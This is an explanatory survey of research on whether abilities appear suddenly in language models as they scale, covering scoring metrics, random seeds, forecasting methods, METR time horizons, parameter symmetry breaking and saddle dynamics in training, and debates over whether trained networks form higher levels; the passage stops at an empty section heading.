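The bend at 2.2 remained for MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option instead of the grade. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, with a probability-based metric. Du and colleagues didn't report this check for the word problems, so exact-match scoring could still account for the bend there.

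Their analysis also exposes a weakness in one of the mirage paper's experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly while a model is only becoming less overconfident. In Du and colleagues' models, the score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but it stayed at 0.75 or above until then.

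They found that performance above chance is zero on one side of the threshold and grows gradually from zero on the other, with no jump. The curve resembles that of the order parameter in Landau's continuous transition, but the resemblance doesn't show that any symmetry has broken.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training data, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^b, where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below and N₀ and b are positive constants. The loss then reaches a threshold η when

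N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/b).

If b is 0.3, halving the distance between the threshold and the floor multiplies the required size by ten. A small error in the estimated loss threshold can therefore cause a large error in the predicted size at which an ability appears. The value 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because the loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens.

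### Chance

A scaling curve usually contains one training run for each model size. Two runs of the same size can differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could add the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly could not.

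Scores that fall into two clusters are enough to produce a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the proportion of successful runs rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% as the networks grow. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump, but its location may depend on the random seeds. On a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave sharp curves and others nearly straight ones.

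The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This counts against the view that a smoother metric always removes the jump. It also complicates the view that an ability arrives at a particular size. No addition network succeeded with fewer than three layers, and most runs with three layers still failed. A single scaling curve can jump at a size well above the one at which the ability first becomes possible.

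Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training each model with 80 seeds. The training text was a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of it was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the smaller models split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored roughly at chance or better. The larger models already reached that level at 10%.

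Much of this split concerns whether a model has learned to answer with one of the offered letters, a modest ability. A sudden gain on MMLU may therefore be weaker evidence of knowledge of history or law than the test's name suggests. It is also unclear how far the result applies to the largest models, which may succeed with nearly every seed.

### Predicting a jump

AI safety researchers care about these disputes because a dangerous ability might appear in a new model before anyone has prepared for it. Snell and colleagues mention deception, help with biological weapons and the writing of malicious software, and say that policymakers will need time to plan for them. If progress is smooth under the right metric, that metric could give a warning, but the ability may still arrive quickly in practice. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time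 finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Someone attacking a computer network, for example, gains little from completing only some of the steps.

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a model would rise above chance, using only models that had not yet done so. They described performance as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which performance starts to improve. They then finetuned weaker models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task. This moved E towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. By fitting a curve to these shifts and extrapolating it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they estimated E for models without finetuning.

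On four tests, the estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. In some cases, they correctly predicted results for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is useful, but it is smaller than the gap between GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model and its largest, which took about 13 times as much computation. The method also needs a known task with examples to train on, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

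Smoother metrics also help with prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, an experiment that used small models to compare 25 collections of training text. With continuous metrics, several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, became more than 80% predictable at 0.01% of the final computation. But this work was about choosing between training texts, which is easier than predicting the size at which a model will first succeed at a task.

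### Steady trends across many tasks

Performance on single tasks can jump while overall progress stays steady. If each of 100 tasks goes from failure to success at a different model size, the average success rate rises one percentage point at a time.

The best-known overall trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025, METR estimated that leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

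Small reductions in a model's error rate can lengthen its horizon. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and the model fails at each with a small probability e. It then completes half of its attempts when the task is about 0.69/e steps long, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halves at regular intervals produces exponential growth in the horizon without any jump.

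The difficulty of real tasks rises less regularly with their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in a model could quickly take it from 3 minutes to 30, so a time horizon can also exaggerate how sudden progress is.

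The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

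A steady trend can also speed up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, but noted that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps. Epoch AI found that progress on several overall measures accelerated around the release of reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps less in areas where answers are hard to check. Such a change in the rate of progress is less abrupt than the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

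Forecasters watch for such changes because a small difference in growth rate compounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They all now thought that an AI researcher better than the best human teams would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. Their argument depends on AI increasingly speeding up its own development, not on any ability appearing suddenly.

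### A change inside the model

These scores and trends don't show whether larger models work differently inside. In the four-digit example, gradual improvement in the same predictions produces a sharp rise in the score. A smooth average could also hide many separate internal changes.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the internal workings of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They used ten models of each size, each trained with a different random seed. Attention heads in these models determine how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier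 on average, though the timing varied by seed.

For each task, Baherwani and colleagues compared a copy of the model saved just before the ability appeared in training with one saved just after. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text in the earlier copy, but some had specialised by the later one. In the repeated-sequence task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the place from which to copy the answer. When the researchers put the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy, it recovered most of the missing performance.

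This is much stronger evidence of a new internal organisation than a jump in a score, because the researchers changed part of the mechanism and the ability appeared. However, they chose the 16 heads because these had the largest effects, and they tested small models on narrow tasks. Their explanation also fits the gradual effect of size that Zhao and colleagues found. If larger models are more likely to learn the necessary pattern before training ends, the pattern can form abruptly in individual models while the proportion of models that have it rises smoothly with size.

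The specialised heads are a new mechanism but not necessarily a new level in the sense of information closure, which swapping attention patterns doesn't test.

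## Does symmetry breaking during training cause jumps in ability?

Baherwani and colleagues found that attention heads can specialise abruptly during training. One proposed explanation is that a network starts with interchangeable parts, and its ability jumps when some of them become different from one another. Training would then break a symmetry in the network's weights, the parameters that multiply the signals passing through it.

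### Symmetries of the weights

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. In a simple network, each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If two neurons exchange all their weights, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ such rearrangements. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, list several common parameter symmetries, including these:

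| Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same | Weights that the change leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange two neurons in a layer | the next layer adds the same numbers | those of two identical neurons |
| Reverse the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | the reversals cancel if the neuron's function is odd, like tanh | all zero |
| Double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones | the changes cancel if the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | all zero |
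| Multiply an attention head's query matrix by an invertible matrix M and its key matrix by M⁻¹ | the head compares tokens using only the product of the two matrices | depends on M; if M reverses one internal direction, both matrices must ignore that direction |

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Two identical neurons affect the loss in the same way, so gradient descent changes them equally and they stay identical. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves this for a general class of layers that includes attention, where the interchangeable units are whole heads. A layer of 64 identical neurons can compute no more than a layer with one, so developers start training from random weights.

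*More is different*-style symmetry breaking and Rosas's theorem both apply to training. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) starts from the fact that gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant of it, are equivariant with respect to rearranging neurons. The training dynamics preserve this symmetry, but a trained network whose neurons all differ breaks it. By Rosas's Corollary 1, the equivariance also makes the set of neurons, without their order, a closed level of the training process, provided the state includes any running averages that the training method keeps. This level describes how the weights change during training, so it isn't evidence of a higher level in what the trained network computes.

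### Two weights

The smallest network with these symmetries multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight w. Suppose that the correct output is s times the input, where s measures the strength of the signal in the data. The loss is

L = ½(s − uw)².

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that learning in larger linear networks can reduce to independent copies of this problem. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

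du/dt = w(s − uw) and dw/dt = u(s − uw).

Let a = uw be the amount of signal that the network has learned. By the product rule,

da/dt = u(dw/dt) + w(du/dt) = (u² + w²)(s − a).

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so u² = w² = a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. Starting from a₀, the network learns half the signal at time

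t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s.

From a₀ = 0.0001, this is 1.7 for s = 3 and 4.6 for s = 1. A network with two separate pairs of weights, one for each signal, would therefore learn them in turn:

| Time | Stronger signal learned (s = 3) | Weaker signal learned (s = 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 4.88 |
| 2 | 84% | 1% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 100% | 4% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 0.30 |
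| 5 | 100% | 69% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 0.00 |

If the network had a single weight a in place of each pair, the equation would be da/dt = s − a. Learning would be fastest at the start, and the network would reach half of either signal at time 0.7.

The plateau comes from the point u = w = 0, which stays the same when both weights change sign or are swapped. The loss has zero slope there in every direction. Moving away from this point lowers the loss if u and w have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs, so it is a saddle point. The slope is small near a saddle, so gradient descent moves slowly. If the weights start with u = −w, they shrink to zero and stay there.

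A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise. With a₀ = 10⁻⁸, the network takes 9.2 units of time instead of 4.6 to learn half of the weaker signal, but it still takes 2.2 units to go from 10% to 90%. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for larger linear networks, where the time spent near each saddle grows logarithmically as the starting size shrinks.

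The saddle exists because of the symmetry, but the starting weights determine whether the network spends a long time near it. If u and w both start at 0.5, the network learns half of the weaker signal by time 0.55 with no visible plateau, even though the loss has the same symmetries as before.

### From saddle to saddle

Wider networks can have many saddles. Zhang and colleagues show that the best solution for a narrow network gives stationary points, where the slope of the loss is zero, in a wider one. One can split a neuron into two copies and divide its outgoing weight between them, or add a neuron whose weights are all zero. The wider network then computes the same function as the narrow one, and under mild conditions the point is a saddle. Training can linger near it until one more neuron becomes active, then move quickly to the best solution for a network with that extra neuron. Researchers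 call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

Neurons can become active one at a time for two reasons. Linear networks learn the stronger signals in the data faster, as in the example with s = 3 and s = 1. In a simplified form of attention, weights grow much faster as they get larger, so the head with the largest starting weights gets far ahead of the others.

A model's parameterization can also change the number of jumps. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates an earlier analysis of two versions of simplified attention. The loss falls sharply once if a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. If the two matrices are separate, the model passes a series of saddle points and learns the directions in the data from strongest to weakest.

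Depth makes the plateaus longer. With three weights in a row, all starting at 0.01, the network takes about 99 units of time to learn half of a signal with s = 1, compared with 4.6 for two such weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a corresponding rule for a broad class of nonlinear networks. If two layers start with weights of size ε, the waiting time grows as log(1/ε). If three or more layers do, it grows as 1/εʳ⁻², where r is the number of layers that start small. The total number of layers matters much less than r.

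Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network does not have to learn features one at a time. In networks with a single output, all the features that first drive learning leave the initial saddle together, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. The loss may therefore fall only once even if the network is learning several features.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can train smoothly from different starting weights, and they call the universality of saddle-to-saddle learning a hypothesis. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that the pattern holds throughout training in general, especially for deeper networks. Saxe and colleagues found that their equations approximated a nonlinear network reasonably well on one task, but thought the agreement probably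 depended on the task.

### Weight decay and phase transitions

Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the two-weight network, the loss becomes

L = ½(s − uw)² + ½γ(u² + w²),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With u = w, this is

L = ½s² − (s − γ)u² + ½u⁴,

which has the form of Landau's free energy, with γ in place of the temperature and s in place of the critical temperature. If γ is greater than s, the lowest loss is at u = 0 and the network learns nothing. If γ is smaller, the lowest points are at u = ±√(s − γ), and the network learns a signal of s − γ. This amount grows continuously from zero as γ falls below s.

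The penalty explicitly breaks the rescaling symmetry, because doubling u and halving w changes u² + w². It leaves the sign symmetry intact, so the choice between two positive weights and two negative ones is still spontaneous.

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves that linear networks with one hidden layer have a continuous transition of this kind when γ equals the strength of the correlation between input and output. Without a hidden layer there is no transition, because the loss for a single weight is lowest at s/(1 + γ), which shrinks as γ grows but never reaches zero.

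With two or more hidden layers, the transition is discontinuous. Three equal weights have the loss

L = ½(s − u³)² + (3/2)γu².

For s = 1, the best solution learns half the signal when γ is just below 0.40 and nothing when γ is just above it. The point u = 0 is also a local minimum for every positive γ, because near zero the penalty grows as u² and the benefit only as u³. Gradient descent that starts close enough to zero gets stuck there unless noise pushes it out. In Ziyin and Ueda's simulations with added noise, the loss of the deeper networks first rose slowly and then fell steeply.

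This phase transition can occur in a network with just two weights, whereas a strict phase transition in a magnet requires an infinite system. Ziyin and Ueda study the lowest point of the loss, which is like studying a magnet at zero temperature, and the position of that point can change abruptly even in a finite system.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with many outputs. As γ falls, the network goes through a series of transitions and learns one more direction in the data at each. In the earlier example, the network would start to learn the stronger signal at γ = 3 and the weaker one at γ = 1. These transitions are differences between fully trained networks with different amounts of weight decay. They show that breaking a symmetry can sharply change what a network learns, but they aren't jumps over training time or model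 size.

### Three hypotheses about learning

Ziyin and colleagues propose that parameter symmetry is the main cause of several patterns in deep learning. They divide the proposal into three hypotheses:

- Dynamics: learning consists mainly of jumps between symmetry groups, either breaking symmetries or restoring them.
- Complexity: a network settles into a symmetry class whose complexity matches that of the function it is learning.
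- Representation: a network needs parameter symmetry to learn hierarchical, invariant representations of its inputs.

To test the first hypothesis, they trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" with fixed random weights. Both networks had five layers of 64 tanh neurons. The student started with weights near zero, so its neurons were almost identical. The researchers sorted the neurons in the student's first layer by the size of their weights and measured the distance between each neuron and the next. They counted a symmetry as broken once this distance passed a threshold. The loss dropped quickly around the times symmetries broke and was flat when none did.

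This agreement in timing is weak evidence that symmetry breaking causes the drops in loss. A neuron with weights near zero contributes almost nothing to the output, so the student can't learn until some of its weights grow, and this growth will usually also make the neurons' weights differ from each other. The size of the weights might therefore track the drops in loss just as well as the number of broken symmetries does.

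The evidence for the complexity hypothesis comes from trained networks. Student networks kept more symmetries when their teacher networks had fewer units, and a small transformer behaved similarly. Two image-recognition transformers with about 80 million and 300 million parameters had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. In a smaller network, the rank of the weights (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) stopped growing with width if training included weight decay or random batches of data.

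For the third hypothesis, Ziyin and colleagues changed the symmetry itself. They trained two copies of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and removed the parameter symmetries from one copy. The final representations of pictures from the same class became nearly identical in the ordinary copy, which is called neural collapse, while they remained noticeably different in the copy without symmetries. Both networks compressed the pictures into a few main directions, but these directions stood out less in the copy without symmetries.

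This is better evidence than the student's loss curve because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause. However, it supports a claim about representations and doesn't show that removing symmetries makes accuracy improve more smoothly.

Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may be neither sufficient nor necessary. Most of their examples also require weight decay, noise or some other form of regularisation, and some of the same patterns can occur without symmetry. They also suggest that symmetry might be a special case of something more fundamental, such as topology.

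*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes adding fixed biases to the attention heads of a language model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which removes their rotational symmetries. The final loss improved under three training methods that at least approximately respect those symmetries. But in one set of eight random seeds, removing the symmetries helped in five cases, made no difference in two and did harm in one. Parameter symmetries can therefore hinder training in a language model, though this experiment, too, does not show whether they cause jumps in ability.

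### A single node in a language model

Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University uses the term "spontaneous symmetry breaking" for the way parts of a network specialise. In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026), Rosner, Gross and colleagues trained a six-block version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing tokens, on 90,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. The attention layer in the last block has 768 output nodes, 64 for each of its 12 heads. They trained a classifier on all 768 nodes, then silenced most of them and checked which missing tokens the classifier could still identify.

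| Active part | Tokens identified at least once | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 3.7 | 40.5% |
| 2 nodes | 8.1 | 23.3% |
| 1 head (64 nodes) | 3,507 | 4.3% |
| 2 heads | 9,867 | 9.3% |
| 12 heads | 23,188 | 36.5% |

Two heads identified more than twice as many tokens as one head, which Rosner and colleagues attribute to cooperation. The high accuracy for one node is misleading because, with only that node active, the classifier answered with one of about four tokens almost regardless of the missing word, and only about 3% of these answers were right.

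Nothing in the training procedure assigns particular tokens to particular heads. The random starting weights make the heads different, and training amplifies the differences. Rosner and colleagues point out that if all the heads started with identical weights and training involved no randomness, they would stay identical and the model would learn almost nothing.

The physics term fits only partly. As in a magnet, the rules are symmetric between interchangeable parts but the outcome is not, and small initial differences determine which outcome occurs. However, Rosner and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics typically requires random thermal motion and an infinite system, whereas their network is finite and can train deterministically. A magnet keeps its direction because the barrier to reversing it grows with its size, while a trained network keeps its specialised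 heads simply because training has stopped. The comparison therefore leaves out the size-dependent barrier that made the magnet's direction a useful higher-level variable.

The small number of tokens or labels per node also has a simpler explanation. In a second test, the researchers trained the model to sort sentences into 64 classes. With one active node, the score for each class is a weight times the node's value, plus a constant, so plotting the scores against that value gives 64 straight lines. The model can predict only the classes whose lines are highest at some value. Single nodes identified about 4.5 classes on average, close to this limit, and the limit was similar in an untrained network. Training mainly changed the node's values so that sentences from a class fell in the range where that class scored highest.

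*More is different in AI* (2026), from the same group, uses results like these to contrast language models with the physical systems Anderson studied. In an ordered magnet, observing one spin over time reveals the state of the whole, so further spins add no information. In a spin glass, a magnet with disordered interactions, even many spins do not reveal the overall state. In a language model, one node gives some information about the task, and more nodes give more. This difference is real, but it concerns how information is spread among the parts, while Anderson's argument was about the new concepts that large systems require.

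### Breaking the symmetry of a task

A task can have symmetries too. For example, the angle between two arrows stays the same when both rotate together. In *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, Chlon and Chlon (2026) show that the best model with limited capacity for a symmetric task may have to break the task's symmetry.

Suppose that a model must compute the cosine of the angle between two arrows of length one:

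x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

If the model can use only two products, it does best with something like x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores one axis. Its answer then changes when the arrows rotate. It could ignore any other axis equally well, so the set of best models is symmetric, although no individual model is.

An attention head faces the same limit when it compares two tokens, because the number of products it can use equals its head dimension. The symmetry of the task sorts the useful directions into blocks, and a symmetric head must use each block completely or not at all. For comparisons of directions in three-dimensional space, the blocks contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. In one of Chlon and Chlon's examples, each direction in the first three blocks contributes 1, 0.64 and 0.36 units of signal respectively:

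| Head dimension | Signal captured by the best head | Signal captured by the best symmetric head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 3.64 | 2.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 4.36 | 3.72 |
| 9 | 4.72 | 4.72 |

Under their assumptions, the extra loss from staying symmetric equals the difference between the two columns divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The best head is symmetric only at dimensions 1, 4, 9 and so on.

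Breaking the symmetry makes improvement with size more gradual here. The best head improves a little with every added dimension, while the symmetric head stays flat from dimension 4 to dimension 7 and then improves sharply. Symmetry breaking can therefore accompany a jump during training and also remove one across model sizes.

Chlon and Chlon trained small networks on this task, limiting capacity only in the head dimension. Heads trained to match the similarity directly were symmetric at dimensions 1, 4, 9 and 16 and broke the symmetry at every other dimension up to 20, as the theory predicted. Realistic attention uses a softmax, which turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. When this attention focused strongly on a few tokens, the simple rule failed, and at 16 of 20 dimensions heads that broke the symmetry did better than every head built from whole blocks.

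How much this effect matters in large models depends on the task. A head of dimension 64 has room for the first eight blocks of directions in three-dimensional space, which contain most of the signal in a smooth similarity. For directions in 16 dimensions, the first four blocks have 1, 16, 135 and 800 dimensions, so a symmetric head of dimension 64 can't use any of the third block. Similarly, a head that must match tokens by identity has to favour some tokens if its dimension is too small.

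### Training time and model size

Saddles can explain why a single network improves suddenly during training. But the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues collected are jumps between models of different sizes, and a jump during training doesn't imply a jump between sizes. In the two-weight example, the formula for the waiting time includes the signal and the starting weights but not the number of parameters. In Ziyin and Ueda's networks with one hidden layer, the transition under weight decay also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, though size has some influence in deeper networks.

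In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derive both kinds of jump from one model and attribute them to different causes. The model learns a list of skills, some of which appear in the training data more often than others. It learns each skill through a product of two weights, as in the example above, so each skill appears after a plateau. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k¹·⁶, the fifth skill takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first.

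A model with N pairs of weights has room for only the N most frequent skills. With unlimited training, a model with four pairs never learns the fifth skill, while one with five learns it completely. This jump between model sizes comes from a lack of room and would happen even if every skill improved smoothly during training.

Nam and colleagues compared their model with a two-layer network that learned five parity tasks. In each task, the network had to work out whether a particular three of 32 bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. After the researchers fitted one constant to the first skill, the model predicted how the other four would appear as training time, the amount of data or the network's width increased. Many skills of this kind also add up to a smooth scaling law for the overall loss.

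Plateaus could still produce jumps in ability between network sizes if training stops before every skill has appeared. Rawal and DeWeese note that the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned by then. Suppose training always stops at time 4, and larger networks learn the weaker signal in the two-weight example faster. A network learning at half the original speed would have learned 0.5% of the signal, one at the original speed 23%, and one at one and a half times the original speed 94%. A moderate increase in learning speed with size would then look like a sudden new ability.

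Some evidence supports this link. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their repeated-sequence task earlier on average. But the two-weight model doesn't explain why larger models would learn faster, and developers often train larger models on more text, so a jump in ability between models may partly come from longer training. Ziyin and colleagues found that the rank of a network's weights can stop growing with width, which also counts against the idea that larger networks simply break more symmetries. A direct test would train networks of many sizes, with and without their parameter symmetries, and check whether removing the symmetries eliminates the jump across sizes. The experiments on ResNet18 and the GPT-2-sized model each removed symmetries at only one size.

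## Do trained networks form higher levels of their own when an ability appears?

An experiment that removed parameter symmetries could show why a network improves suddenly, but not whether the improved network has a higher level, meaning a compact variable inside it that follows its own law. Researchers looking for such a level must first choose which system to study, and there are several candidates in language models.

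### Text, training and size

| System | Microstate | One step of time |
|---|---|---|
| a trained model writing text | the text so far, with the activations it produces | one more token |
| a model in training | the weights, with any running averages the training method keeps | one update |
| models of different sizes | none that carries over from one model to the next | none |

A trained model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, picking one at random and repeating. Its weights no longer change, so the text so far determines its activations, the numbers that its neurons and attention heads produce. Anything one reads off the activations is therefore a coarse-graining of the text so far, and information closure as Rosas defines it applies directly. (If the model is reading someone else's text, the next token comes from outside, and the system has to include the writer.)

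*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also looks for higher levels in the training process, by studying when a few numbers can follow a closed law as the weights change. The simplest case is the network with two weights that multiply its input in turn. Suppose the product of the weights should be 2. Weights of 1 and 1 have the product 1, and so do weights of 2 and ½, but gradient descent raises the product at a rate of 2 from the equal weights and 4.25 from the unequal ones. The product is therefore not a closed level, because its value alone doesn't determine how fast it changes. Adding the sum of the squared weights makes the description closed, but it then has two numbers, as many as the network has weights.

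Wang and colleagues did find a real reduction in a larger network, which had 240 ReLU neurons with three parameters each and was trained on three inputs. They sorted the neurons into three groups by which inputs activated them and recorded five averages for each group, such as the average product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. These 15 numbers obey a closed law. They reproduced the outputs of the 720-parameter network with an error of about 10⁻¹³, as long as no neuron switched on or off for any input. Wang and colleagues also found that the averages at the start of training differed from their values in a very wide network by an amount that shrank roughly as 1/√m as the number of neurons, m, increased, just as temperature fluctuations in a gas shrink with the number of molecules.

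The 15 numbers give the outputs only for the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth, exact summary of the outputs for every input needs at least two numbers per neuron, or 480 instead of 720. An ability shows in how a network handles new inputs, so a closed level of this kind can describe how a network fits its data without describing what it learns to do.

Models of different sizes do not form a process, because a model with 13 billion parameters doesn't turn into one with 175 billion. There is therefore no transition probability for a symmetry to preserve and no future for a variable to predict. A researcher can still look for closed levels inside each model and plot the results against size. The closure theorems apply to each model separately, but they don't explain why a level would appear at one size rather than another.

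### What a jump leaves out

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a sudden rise in a benchmark score is no evidence of emergence by itself. At minimum, they want to see a coarse-graining within the network that gives a shorter description of its behaviour and still predicts it, so that the individual weights and activations can be ignored. That is close to information closure with a requirement of compression added. They list five conditions and use the word "emergence" when at least some of them hold:

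- Scaling: adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simple description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation needs a new description.
- Compression: the model uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
- Novel bases: the model finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities.
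- Generalisation: what the system learned on one task helps it with different ones.

The condition on criticality requires a new organisation, so a jump in accuracy alone does not satisfy it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last control loop, and nobody would call the resulting jump emergent. They also question the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a huge body of human writing. They do not accept double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as models grow, as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can show it too. They are more impressed by unpublished work from Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak of double descent coincided with a change in the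 statistics of a network's weights.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergent order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, as when oxygen and silicon atoms form a quartz crystal that generates a voltage under pressure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts take in structure from a complex environment, as organisms do through evolution and language models do through training. Training adjusts every weight individually, so a new ability may be something that the training text more or less programmed into the network. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish emergence in language models, and researchers must also identify the internal mechanism.

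That conclusion is sound, but the distinction matters less for information closure, which concerns how a level behaves regardless of its origin. Software, for example, is a closed level that engineers created deliberately.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead that the abilities are genuinely emergent. He says they belong to the whole network and that nobody can in practice derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. He also compares networks to the weather because both are sensitive to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again. This sensitivity makes the final weights hard to predict, but it isn't evidence of a higher level, because such details shouldn't matter at a higher level. Finding the same compact variable in networks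 with very different weights would be better evidence.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that language models have "emergent intelligence", by which they mean the ability to solve a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas that can be adapted by analogy. They compare the models to a large collection of calculators, which is highly capable but can't turn one rule into another. That comparison now understates what the models can do, because in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. No calculator does that, and no model can have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist. But the proofs don't settle whether the models have emergent intelligence, because the criterion also concerns economy. Krakauer and colleagues regard doing more with less as the mark of human intelligence, and a finished proof doesn't show how much computation or how many failed attempts came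 before it. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell still argued that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do.

### The Othello board

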